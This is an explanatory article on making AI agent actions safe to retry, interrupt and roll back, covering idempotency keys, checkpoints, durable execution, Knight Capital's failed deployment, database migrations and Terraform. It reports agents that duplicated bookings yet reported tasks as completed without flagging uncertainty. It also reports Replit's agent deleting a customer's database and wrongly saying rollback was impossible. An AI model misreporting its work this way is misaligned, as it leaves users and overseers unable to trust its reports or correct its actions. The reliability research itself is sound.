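Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee exactly-once effects if a request may take effect after an unlimited delay. Suppose a harness always gets the traveller a room within ten minutes if the original request was lost, which means it must send a second request within that time. Now suppose the original is instead stuck in a queue for fifteen minutes. Every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the harness again sends a second request. The hotel books one room for that request and another when the original leaves the queue.

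Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a harness that waits an hour will book twice if the original call takes much longer than an hour. A better model doesn't help either, because the proof covers any policy that bases its decisions on what it can observe.

The proof assumes that the service creates a new booking for every request and does not accept keys, and that the harness always completes the task when the original request was lost. A harness that stops and reports the uncertainty never books twice, but may leave the traveller without a room. If the hotel guarantees that no request takes effect more than two minutes after it was sent, the harness can wait two minutes, plus the time a booking takes to appear in the hotel's list, and then check the list. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

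### Why keys are enough

Li's other proposition is that keys solve the problem if the service carries out each key's request at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The harness then keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement.

Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a delayed original and any duplicates the network creates, so at most one takes effect. The harness keeps sending the request until the service acknowledges it, so at least one takes effect. The hotel therefore books exactly one room.

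The original request has to carry the key too, because if the harness adds one only when it retries, the hotel can't connect the retry with a delayed original. Real services meet Li's conditions only within limits. Stripe's older API doesn't keep keys forever, and if it has stored a 500 error for a key, resending the request with the same key never produces a confirmation.

### What the models did

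In the textbook case, where only the acknowledgement was lost, the six frontier models in the study duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But the frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the request was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered it twice.

The 74% is weak evidence of the models' judgement. A double delivery causes no error for a model to react to, so only a key sent in advance can prevent the duplicate, and all six models scored 74% or 75%. The figure would have been lower if more services in the sandbox had accepted keys. The models differed more when requests were in flight, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Astra avoided a duplicate by asking a simulated human operator instead of posting again.

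All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating an in-flight request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had allowed for the documented delay before new entries appear in a list, but they counted it from the timeout, before the request had taken effect.

Agents duplicated only 13% of the actions they had no way to check, because they usually asked the operator first, compared with 28% to 31% of the unprotected actions they could check. LIMBO's operator always tells the truth and answers within 15 minutes, but a real operator may not be available when the agent asks.

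In LIMBO's standard setup, only billing and one social platform accept keys. Li then gave every write that needed one a key option and ran four of the models again, including one of the weaker ones:

| Fault | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys available on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the action took effect | 21% | 6% |
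| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Batch half done | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Nobody told the agents to use keys, but they attached one in 98% of episodes. Agents repeated an in-flight request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two other cases an agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries duplicated the action.

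Waiting worked well when the delay was short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got exactly-once effects in 99% of episodes, compared with 91% for agents using keys. When the delay could last up to two hours, waiting an hour achieved only 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes. Agents using keys reached 92% in under a minute.

The harness alone made little difference, but additions to it could make results worse. Many software libraries automatically repeat a failed request without notifying the program that called them. When Li added this behaviour, the share of episodes with exactly-once effects fell from 72% to 50%, because the request was repeated before the model could check anything. He also tested a safety layer, with a notice to the model that the layer would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator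 less often, and its duplicate rate on in-flight requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with duplicates in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Every task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the duplicate rate for in-flight requests rose from 58% to 71%, so agents with ordinary instructions may duplicate actions more often.

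The percentages depend on simulated services and on delays that Li chose. He also added the experiment with keys on every write after registering his original plan. The two proofs don't depend on any of this, so the finding that services need to accept keys is much better supported than the exact percentages.

### When the agent rewords its request

An ordinary program that restarts from saved data can usually send exactly the same request again, but a model that writes the request afresh may phrase it differently. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, note that rounding differences in the hardware can cause this even with deliberate randomness switched off. They also show that an agent restored from a checkpoint can pay someone twice. Rewording the request changes any key computed from its text, so the key no longer identifies the retry as a repeat.

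Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose such a key:

key = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash turns its inputs into a short code, and if any input changes, the code almost certainly changes too. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the interval in which the call falls. Suppose each bucket lasts ten minutes and the agent books a room with a note to the hotel:

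| Attempt | Time | Note to the hotel | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10:03 | "Late arrival, around 11 pm" | A | One room |
| Identical retry | 10:05 | "Late arrival, around 11 pm" | A | The hotel recognises the repeat |
| Reworded retry | 10:05 | "We expect to arrive at about 11 pm" | B | A second room |
| Identical retry in the next bucket | 10:11 | "Late arrival, around 11 pm" | C | A second room |

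A retry 30 seconds after the original has a 5% chance of falling into the next ten-minute bucket. Hour-long buckets would reduce this to under 1%, but they would make it more likely that two separate bookings are treated as one. If the user wants two identical rooms for the same nights, both requests can get the same key, and the hotel then returns the first confirmation twice and books only one room. Including the agent's ID in the key can also cause a double booking, since a recovery process with its own ID would compute a different key.

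In Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm, the software around the tool receives the key once and uses it for every attempt, so a retry within the same call keeps its key even if it crosses a bucket boundary. The formula fails when something has to compute the key again, such as after someone kills the harness, or when the model makes a new call for the same room.

Before retrying, the same software also checks whether the action has already happened. Mansoor and colleagues tested it in 300 simulated runs of two tasks, using one small model. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% for setting up a customer account, and from 76% to 20% for recording an invoice. But the comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so it was easy to beat. They note that the software can fail when its check uses outdated information. A stable key that the tool recognised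 would have made retries harmless even then, but they didn't test keys separately.

Li added a similar check, without keys, to his agents. It made almost no difference for the three strongest models he tried it on, which already checked on their own. For the weakest model, it reduced duplicates from 40% to 35%.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, computes the key from selected fields instead of the whole request. For a hotel booking, the developer could select the dates and the guest's name and leave out the note. Rewording the note would then leave the key unchanged, but a request for two identical rooms would still produce only one booking. If the selected fields include text that the model writes, such as the title of a support ticket, a reworded retry still gets a new key and can repeat the action. Both problems arise because comparing hashes shows only whether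 two requests have the same content, not whether they belong to the same action.

### Where to create and store the key

The harness should therefore create a random key for each intended action and, before the first attempt, save it to disk with the complete request. Both belong in the harness's log of pending bookings, outside the conversation history. Stripe gives similar advice for programs that may restart during an operation. Li recommends that the harness also replace any key the model supplies on a retry with the saved one, because a new key could let the action run twice.

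After a restart, the harness looks for bookings marked as pending and resends the stored requests, word for word, with the stored keys. It should do this before the model continues, so that the model receives confirmation that the room is booked and doesn't need to write a new request.

The model may still request a room while an earlier request is pending. To tell whether the new request is a repeat or is for a second room, the harness can number the steps in the agent's plan and keep one key for each. "Book room 1" and "book room 2" are then separate actions even if their requests are identical. If a new call doesn't clearly belong to a step, the harness should hold it until the pending one is resolved. If it's still unclear after that, the harness should ask the user.

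Another reason to keep keys away from the model is that a label can lead it to use the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave agents the valid key for an interrupted request and, in some cases, a second, useless key. When the useless key was labelled "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", it did so in only 10, used the wrong key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The tests covered only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off, but a label can't mislead a harness that looks up the key in its own records.

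Liu and colleagues also say that before retrying without a valid key, the harness needs proof that the original call has ended without taking effect and can't take effect later. An empty list of bookings doesn't prove this, because the original call may still be in a queue.

If the hotel's booking service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the harness can put its own reference, such as "trip 12, room 1", in the note field so it can search for the booking later. Stripe recommends attaching a similar identifier to payments. The harness should also switch off automatic retries for that service. If a search still finds no booking after a reasonable wait, a person should decide whether to risk a second one.

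### When the user no longer wants the room

Retrying with the original key is the right way to finish a booking but a poor way to check whether one exists, because if the original request was lost, the retry will book a room even if the user has called off the trip. Searching the hotel's list of bookings avoids this, but the original request could still arrive after the search and create a booking.

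The harness can resend the request until the hotel confirms, then cancel for the hotel's 40-euro fee. If the original request was lost, this wastes 40 euros. If the harness only searches and a booking appears after its last search, the user may pay the full 300 euros, 260 more than cancelling would have cost. Searching alone is therefore cheaper on average if a late booking is less than about 15% as likely as a lost request. The harness would not need to guess if the hotel let it cancel a key and then refused any delayed request carrying that key.

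## Checkpoints, rollback and resuming

An idempotency key makes one call safe to repeat, but a harness that restarts mid-task also needs a record of which steps are finished and what the agent was about to do next. That record is a checkpoint, a saved copy of state. The agent can resume from a checkpoint, or someone can return it to an earlier one, which is called a rollback. How much resuming or rolling back can repair depends on what the checkpoint contains.

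### What a checkpoint covers

A task's state is spread over the agent's conversation and plan, the files and running programs on its machine, and the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save checkpoints for agents and found that they differ in how much of this state they save. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the conversation and the progress of the task. Cline, a coding agent, and Hermes, a general-purpose one, save project files. E2B, which provides sandboxes (isolated computers for agents to work in), saves the whole sandbox, including the memory of running programs. A checkpoint cannot cover the outside world, so restoring one does not cancel a hotel booking or reverse a bank transfer.

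Suppose an agent has written an itinerary to a file, started a program that watches car prices, and booked a hotel room. Then its sandbox crashes and loses everything in it.

| What the checkpoint contains | Itinerary file | Price-watching program | Hotel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Lost | Stopped | Still exists |
| Conversation and files | Restored | Stopped | Still exists |
| Conversation, files and running programs | Restored | Running again | Still exists |

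In the first row, the restored conversation still includes the steps that wrote the file and started the program, so the agent carries on as though both existed. The hotel booking causes no trouble, because the user still wants it. But if someone rolls the agent back to before the booking, the agent has no record of a room the user is paying for.

The limits of a checkpoint are easy to overlook. Hermes, for example, leaves out any file larger than 10 megabytes. *Planarian* (2026) describes a newer system whose checkpoints cover only one container, so rolling back doesn't undo changes the agent made to files elsewhere.

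### How much the missing state matters

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, tested this by crashing sandboxes. They chose tasks that an agent could solve when nothing went wrong, crashed the sandbox once at a random moment in each, and replayed the model's recorded answers so that only the method of recovery differed. Crab is their own system, which saves files and running programs when they change. The table shows how often the task still succeeded:

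| What recovery restored | Terminal tasks, Claude Code | Terminal tasks, iFlow | Code repair, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Everything Crab saved | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files was enough for code repair, where only the final patch counts, but the terminal tasks often also needed a program that had been running in the background.

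A live model can sometimes rebuild what is missing, but replayed answers can't. In a smaller test with 50 terminal tasks, success with only the conversation restored was 6% under replay and 28% with a live model. With files restored as well, success was 48% under replay but 34% with a live model. Wu, Chang and colleagues explain that an agent may notice something is missing and try to fix it in ways that disturb the task further. Relying on the agent to work out its own recovery is therefore risky.

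Saving everything after every step avoids the problem but is slow. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, it made Claude Code's terminal tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab saves less by checking what each step changed:

1. The agent finishes its commands and sends the results to the model. Crab sits between the two, so it can tell that a step has ended.
2. Crab checks whether any files, running programs or program memory have changed since the last checkpoint.
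3. If they have, Crab saves the changed part while the model is working on its answer.
4. If the answer arrives first, Crab holds it back until the checkpoint is complete.

Crab looks at the effects of each step to decide whether there is anything worth saving, because it is hard to tell from the text of a command what it will do. A command that runs a script might only print a line, or it might start a server. When Wu, Chang and colleagues labelled 2,063 steps by hand, they found no change that Crab had missed. Up to 87% of steps changed nothing worth saving, and tasks took at most 1.9% longer with Crab than they would have without a crash or any checkpoints.

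Crab has a weakness with commands that affect things outside the sandbox. If the agent runs outside the sandbox and a command is in progress when the sandbox crashes, Crab restores the sandbox and sends the command again without telling the agent. This is fine for a command that edits files in the sandbox, because the restore undoes the first attempt. But if the command sends an email, the recipient may get it twice.

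*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) made checkpoints faster still. Between two steps of a coding agent, only about 12% of its program memory and 0.005% of its file data changed on average, so the system saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current layer of edits and adds an empty layer on top, and a rollback switches back to the older layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen duplicate of the agent's program and copies that duplicate to roll back. A checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent is already waiting for the model. A rollback takes about 2 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 for E2B in the same tests.

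The speed mainly helps agents that try one fix, go back and try another. Someone who has pressed stop will hardly notice the difference between 2 milliseconds and half a second. Fast checkpoints still help them, though, because a harness that can take one after every step loses very little work in a rollback. Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox does not undo changes on remote services. After a restore, the agent can safely repeat a download, but a write to a remote database needs a transaction, delayed release or a compensating action.

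### Snapshots that fit together

When an agent resumes from a checkpoint, its files and conversation history have to come from the same moment. Suppose an agent patches a faulty file, tests it and notes in its conversation that the tests passed. If someone then restores the file from before the patch but keeps the later conversation, the agent may submit the faulty file as tested. If they instead keep the patched file but restore the conversation from before the patch, the agent may apply the patch twice.

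Chandy and Lamport dealt with this problem in the 1980s for computers that exchange messages. Their snapshots are consistent, meaning that if a snapshot includes an event, it also includes everything that led to that event. For example, if a snapshot shows that one computer has received a message, it must also show that another computer sent it. Wu, Li and colleagues apply the same rule to agents, so if the checkpoint includes the passed test, it must also include the patch.

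DeltaBox follows this rule by copying files and memory while the agent is idle between steps. It lists a checkpoint as available only once both copies are in place, and after a rollback it gives the agent no new command until the files match. If a stop arrives during a step, the system has to finish the step or return to the previous checkpoint.

### The output commit problem

Even a consistent snapshot can conflict with the outside world. If an agent books a room and then returns to a checkpoint from before the booking, the hotel holds a reservation that the restored agent has no record of making. Researchers who study rollback recovery call this the output commit problem (see the 2002 survey by Elnozahy and colleagues). The usual rule is that before a program sends anything to the outside world, it must save enough to guarantee that it can recover the state it was in when it sent the message.

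This rule preserves the program's reason for making a booking, but the program may still book twice. Recovery may return it to the point just before the call, with no way to tell whether the call went out. Changing the order of the steps does not help. A crash between the steps can lead to a second booking if the harness books first and records it afterwards, or leave the room unbooked if the harness records the booking as done before making it.

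Wu, Li and colleagues tried both acting first and recording first on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first went wrong in 90 cases and recording first in 93. Neither order is safe, but because the failure always came at the worst moment, these results don't measure how often crashes do harm. A pending entry in the log shows which calls are in doubt, but the harness still needs support from the hotel's system, such as an idempotency key, to resolve them.

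### Durable execution

Durable execution resumes a program from a record of its steps. The harness logs the result of each step. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning but uses the logged results instead of repeating those steps, so the program soon reaches the point where it stopped. Restate is one platform that works this way, and its cancellations take effect at the next stored step.

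For an agent, the model's answers have to go into the log too, because the model may choose differently the second time. Suppose the harness crashes while it is waiting for the hotel's reply:

| Step | What the log holds | Restart without the log | Restart with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses a flight | The morning flight | The model chooses the evening flight | The harness reuses the first choice |
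| The harness books it | The booking reference | The harness books a second flight | The harness reuses the reference |
| The model chooses a hotel | Hotel A | The model chooses Hotel B | The harness reuses the first choice |
| The harness books a room | A request without a reply | The harness books a room at Hotel B | The harness resends the request to Hotel A with its original key |

Without the log, the traveller has two flights and one or two rooms. If the second bookings cost the same as the first, the bill could reach 1,400 euros instead of 700. Idempotency keys alone would not have prevented this, because the bookings for the evening flight and Hotel B are new requests with new keys.

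Crab does something similar for an agent that runs inside the sandbox. To save time, it does not copy the agent's memory at every step, so after a restore the agent may be at step 2 while the files are at step 3. When the agent repeats its request to the model for step 3, Crab returns stored responses until the agent has caught up, and no command runs twice.

Not every framework that can resume a task works this way. According to Wu, Li and colleagues, LangGraph repeats the steps after the checkpoint, including model and tool calls, whereas CrewAI skips the tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete. Checkpoint replay, which also repeats steps, sent messages from abandoned tasks when Mohammadi and colleagues compared it with Atomix. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) proposes a machine-checked contract for what checkpoint, interrupt and resume should mean.

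Durable execution suits crashes better than deliberate stops. If an operator kills an agent because it is deleting the wrong emails, a platform that restarts unfinished work could restart the agent at the same step, with the same decision to delete. The stop therefore has to be logged too, and the platform has to check for it before resuming any work.

Prices and free rooms in the log may also be out of date by then, so the harness should look them up again before the model makes a new decision.

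### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

A checkpoint can be undamaged, and the restore can work exactly as documented, and the agent may still continue from a situation that never existed. Wu, Li and colleagues describe five ways this happens. They ran 347 tasks in each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and counted how many of the 1,735 runs had each problem:

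| Problem | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out state that the agent needs | The plan comes back, but the itinerary file does not | 67% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The test result is newer than the file | 28% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The guest list includes someone who has since left the company | 11% |
| The agent makes a different choice the second time | A random selection of tests now misses the fault | 68% |
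| The agent loses its record of something it did outside | The user is paying for a room the agent knows nothing about | 2% |

Saving the whole sandbox eliminated the first two problems in E2B. In about 70% of runs with Hermes and Cline, the restored state mixed parts from different moments. Cline lets a user restore the files or the conversation separately. Hermes restores the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation.

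Most of the test tasks involved local files, databases or simulated rooms, so the agents rarely did anything in the outside world that could outlast a rollback. The low figure in the last row therefore isn't evidence that rollback is safe for a task like booking a trip. Wu, Li and colleagues counted a problem if the affected state or result could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it did any harm, so the high figures don't mean that two-thirds of restores do damage. AI agents carried out the analysis, but a manual check found that nearly 99% of the problems they reported were real.

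### Which checkpoint to return to

The newest checkpoint preserves the most work, but it is also the closest to whatever went wrong. Inspect, a model-testing program from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save a checkpoint every three turns and restores the latest one on a retry. This makes sense after a crash, which usually has nothing to do with the quality of the agent's work, but less sense when someone has stopped the agent for doing the work badly.

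*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that a saved state is not automatically a valid place to resume. In its main example, checkpoint A holds an approved version of a document, and the newer checkpoint B holds an edit that failed a check. A tool then fails. Starting over would waste the approved work, and returning to B would bring back the rejected edit. The harness should return to A if the approval still applies.

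They tested this with 20 documents that a model had rewritten so that each broke a rule, such as keeping a particular heading. A harness that used the latest checkpoint restored the rejected version all 20 times, while one that used the approvals restored the approved version every time. A model then repaired each restored document, and every final document passed its check under both methods, so testing the finished work would not have revealed that the first harness had restored the rejected version.

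Zhang and Liu built each case so that the newest checkpoint was the wrong one, and they supplied the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. The starting point matters even when the final document passes its check, because each check tested only for an exact piece of text. A repaired document could contain the right heading and still keep other bad changes from the rejected draft.

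Going back to an approved checkpoint need not waste much work. When a task failed at its eighth step, starting again brought the total to 16 step attempts, while resuming from the checkpoint before the failure brought it to nine. But saving this much work depends on having a checkpoint after each step. If the last approved checkpoint is from the day before, the user may prefer to repair the newer version.

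Sometimes there is a good checkpoint but no safe way to continue from it. If a payment may or may not have gone through, the approved document is still approved, but repeating the payment could charge the customer twice. Zhang and Liu propose that the harness should then refuse to continue automatically and hand the task to a person. They built a separate prototype to test this. In 36 runs, it continued in the 12 cases where the rules required it and stopped in the other 24, where an approval had expired or an outside action was unresolved. This shows that a harness can enforce such a rule once it has the facts, but it is harder to find out whether the payment went through.

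### Reports from real use

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of how recovery works outside the laboratory. The study covered 50 systems: 12 platforms for long-running agents, 26 coding agents and 12 research systems. For each, Hapuarachchi checked whether anyone had reported using any of eight recovery mechanisms in a real run, and whether the run had recovered.

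Hapuarachchi fixed the rules before collecting any data. Two AI coding agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, then searched for evidence and graded it without seeing each other's work. They agreed on 298 of 400 grades for the mechanisms. Other AI agents settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every grade against its source himself.

The search found 128 reports of real use, each about one mechanism in one system. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in one of 27 reports, led to a partial recovery in 13 and failed in 13. Some users could resume only after deleting leftover lock files by hand, and others got their session back without its settings. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad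 edit and lost his own unsaved changes with it. In Kilo Code, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

Logs did best, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no failures, because they let people find out what had happened and repair it. Human approval and interruption had seven full recoveries and nine failures in 22 reports. None of the 38 platforms and coding agents offered compensation, such as cancelling a hotel room, for an agent's actions in outside systems. Two could clean up only their own internal records when a later step failed. Some of the research systems offer compensation, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone relying on it in real work.

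These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something breaks. Suppose a resume function works in 99% of 10,000 attempts. If one in 20 users who hit a failure reports it, and one in 10,000 users reports a success, there will be about five public reports of failure and one of success. The comparison between mechanisms may also be skewed, since users whose logs didn't help probably complain about the original fault rather than the log.

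The grading has weaknesses too, since two models can make the same mistake and no second person graded the evidence independently of Hapuarachchi. He also co-authored Robust Agent Compensation, one of the research systems in the study, though he graded it only from public sources. Still, the study establishes that resuming and undoing have failed for real users in many products, and that developers can't yet point to much public evidence that they work.

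Replit's agent deleted a customer's database and said a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. A Replit spokesman later told IT Brew that the agent's claim was a hallucination. The rollback became news because the deletion was dramatic and the agent was wrong. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, would have had little reason to write about a rollback that simply worked after an ordinary mistake.

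The rollback worked because Replit's checkpoints covered the database. Claude Code's file checkpoints would not have covered it. Users who want to know whether they can undo an action should therefore check the harness or the service, which can show which checkpoints exist and what they contain.

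## Half-finished software deployments and database migrations

Rolling back to an earlier version can do harm even when the saved copy is intact. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after a software update reached only seven of its eight servers. Its engineers made the problem worse by removing the update from those seven. No AI was involved, but the case shows in unusual detail what can happen when a system keeps running after a partial update.

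### Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces the loss to unused code in Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing whether the function still worked.

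In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no mark on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight copied the code to its servers over several days, but a technician missed the eighth server and no one else checked the work.

This half-finished deployment did no damage until orders with the flag arrived on 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer knew when to stop. While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers uninstalled the new code from the seven healthy servers:

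| Code on the server | Orders without the flag | Orders with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Normal trading | Power Peg sends orders without limit |
| New | Normal trading | The new programme works |

The rollback returned seven servers to the old code while flagged orders were still coming in. That code had been harmless for years only because no order used the flag. Rolling back to an earlier version is safe only if the rest of the system is still compatible with it. Knight could have stopped accepting flagged orders before removing the new code, or it could have disconnected the router from the market without diagnosing the fault. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

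In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. The loss averaged about 10 million dollars a minute, so almost any problem caused by halting immediately would have cost less than continuing to diagnose the fault. The trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, which changed what other investors paid or received.

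Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm later paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

### A migration stopped after the second statement

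A database migration changes the structure of a database, such as its tables and columns, and often the data too. Suppose a shop runs a migration that renames the column client_id to customer_id in its orders, invoices and returns tables. The old version of the shop's program uses client_id in all three tables, and the new version uses customer_id. Someone stops the migration after the second of its three statements.

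| Moment of the stop | Tables renamed in PostgreSQL, using one transaction | Tables renamed in MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| After the first statement | None | Orders |
| After the second statement | None | Orders and invoices |
| After the third, before the commit | None | All three |
| After the commit | All three | All three |

PostgreSQL undoes both renames, so the old program still works. It can do this because its write-ahead log covers changes to the structure as well as the data. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* lists adding and dropping databases and tablespaces (storage locations) as the exceptions.

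In MySQL, stopping after the second statement leaves the database incompatible with both the old program, which fails on orders and invoices, and the new one, which fails on returns. Running the migration again fails because its first statement refers to a column in orders that no longer exists. Someone has to inspect the tables, then either run the third statement or reverse the first two.

MySQL makes each DDL statement (one that defines a database's structure) atomic, even if the server halts in the middle of it. But Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5* warns that "Atomic DDL is not transactional DDL". Each DDL statement commits any open transaction, so a developer who wraps a MySQL migration in a transaction may wrongly believe that a rollback will undo it. The PostgreSQL wiki demonstrates this by creating a table, adding a row and rolling back. PostgreSQL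 removed both the table and the row, MySQL 5.0 kept both, and MySQL 5.5, with automatic commits switched off, removed only the row. Those versions are old, but Bytebase confirms that MySQL 8 still cannot group several structural changes into one transaction.

An agent can lose PostgreSQL's protection without noticing if its database tool opens a new connection for every call. PostgreSQL then commits each rename separately, so a stop after the second leaves the third undone, as in MySQL. To prevent this, the agent has to send all three statements in one call.

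An agent's open transaction can also block a migration of the orders table, even if the agent has only read from it. New reads of the table then queue behind the migration, so customers may be unable to see their orders. With a short lock timeout, the migration is cancelled if it waits too long and can be retried later.

### Expand and contract

Even an atomic migration changes only the database. The shop's program may run on eight servers that receive the new version one after another, so for a while some servers query a column that the database no longer has. Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* points out that renaming a column in one step works if nobody is using the system, but fails when old and new code run at the same time.

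The expand-and-contract method makes the change in stages that both versions can tolerate. Santos, in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky, who presented it in a 2010 talk. For the shop's orders table, the stages could be:

1. Add an empty customer_id column beside client_id.
2. Update the program to write to both columns but still read client_id. Hodgson (2023) calls this a dual write.
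3. Copy the values from older orders into customer_id.
4. Update the program to read customer_id, while still writing to both columns.
5. Update the program to write only to customer_id.
6. Drop client_id.

If someone stops the work during any of the middle stages, the shop can keep trading:

| Stage interrupted | What the servers do | Why the shop still works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Some write only to client_id, others to both | All read client_id, which is complete |
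| 3 | All write to both | None reads the half-filled column |
| 4 | Some read client_id, others customer_id | Both columns hold the same values |
| 5 | Some write to both, others only to customer_id | All read customer_id, which is complete |

The shop can stay at any of these points for weeks because users are unaffected and nothing needs repair. An interrupted copy can resume with the orders whose customer_id is still empty. The method therefore creates safe interruption points, which a direct rename lacks. However, it requires a few more deployments, duplicates some data and carries the risk that the team never removes the old column.

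But each stage is compatible only with the ones next to it. Suppose that in stage 2 the shop fails to update one server, as Knight did. That server keeps writing only to client_id, so orders it takes after the copy have an empty customer_id, and in stage 4 the other servers can't look up who placed them. Somebody has to check every server before each stage begins. Open Practice Library's *Expand and Contract Pattern* suggests a database trigger that fills in the new column whenever a program writes to the old one. The missed server would then do no harm until stage 5, when orders from the updated servers no longer have a client_id for it to read.

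Rolling back has the same limit. Once servers write only to customer_id, the program from stage 2 would miss the newest customers' IDs, so the team would have to copy those values back to the old column before returning to it. Dropping the old column is the only step that deletes anything, so it makes sense to wait until the new version has run for a while, and to require a person's approval for that step alone.

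Knight's update gave an existing flag a new meaning instead of expanding the system with a new flag, while old code that understood the earlier meaning was still in place. If it had used a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored it, and a few customers would have missed out on the new programme.

### Terraform's two interrupts

Some deployments also create servers and databases. HashiCorp's Terraform reads a description of the cloud resources a developer wants and makes the cloud match it. Its `plan` command lists the necessary changes, `apply` carries them out, and `destroy` deletes the resources that Terraform manages.

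Terraform tracks those resources in a state file that links each item in the description to a real object, such as a particular server. HashiCorp's *State* explains that this file is stored on the user's computer by default, and recommends remote storage because a local file is easy to lose. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to create the existing servers again. Early prototypes used labels attached to the cloud resources instead, but according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, not every resource or cloud provider supports labels.

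When a user presses Ctrl-C once during an apply, Terraform signals its providers (the plug-ins that deal with each cloud service) to stop, waits for the requests in progress and saves the state. If this happens while Terraform is creating the third of five resources, it usually finishes the third and records all three. A user reports this result in carrymec's *How do I get interrupt execution results and then resume apply*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. The next run creates only the remaining two.

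Pressing Ctrl-C again ends Terraform immediately, with a warning that data loss may have occurred. Another forum thread, *Control+C interrupts while performing terraform apply, how to recover*, describes a double interrupt while Terraform was creating the last of five resources. The fifth resource existed in the cloud but not in the state file. Later runs spent half an hour or more trying to create it before reporting that it already existed, and the destroy command ignored it. Someone has to find the resource and either delete it by hand or add it to the state file.

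Terraform can be slow to stop after the first interrupt because it cannot force a provider to finish, so people interrupt it again. In a log from *Stop operation / graceful shutdown is not working as expected*, Terraform had been creating one cluster of servers for an hour and 25 minutes when the user interrupted it for the second time.

In HashiCorp's hosted version, the button for an immediate halt appears only after a normal cancel has had time to work, and only administrators can use it, according to *Manage and view runs*. This is reasonable for servers, where an abrupt stop leaves untracked resources that cost money every hour. It would be a bad rule for an agent that is deleting emails, or for Knight's router, because the harm continues while the operator waits for the button.

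Terraform also locks the state during a run so that two runs can't change it at once. A run that ends abruptly may leave its lock behind and block the next run. An administrator can remove the lock by giving its ID, but HashiCorp's *State Locking* warns that two processes may then write to the state if the first run is still going. The administrator has to confirm that the first run has ended before removing the lock.

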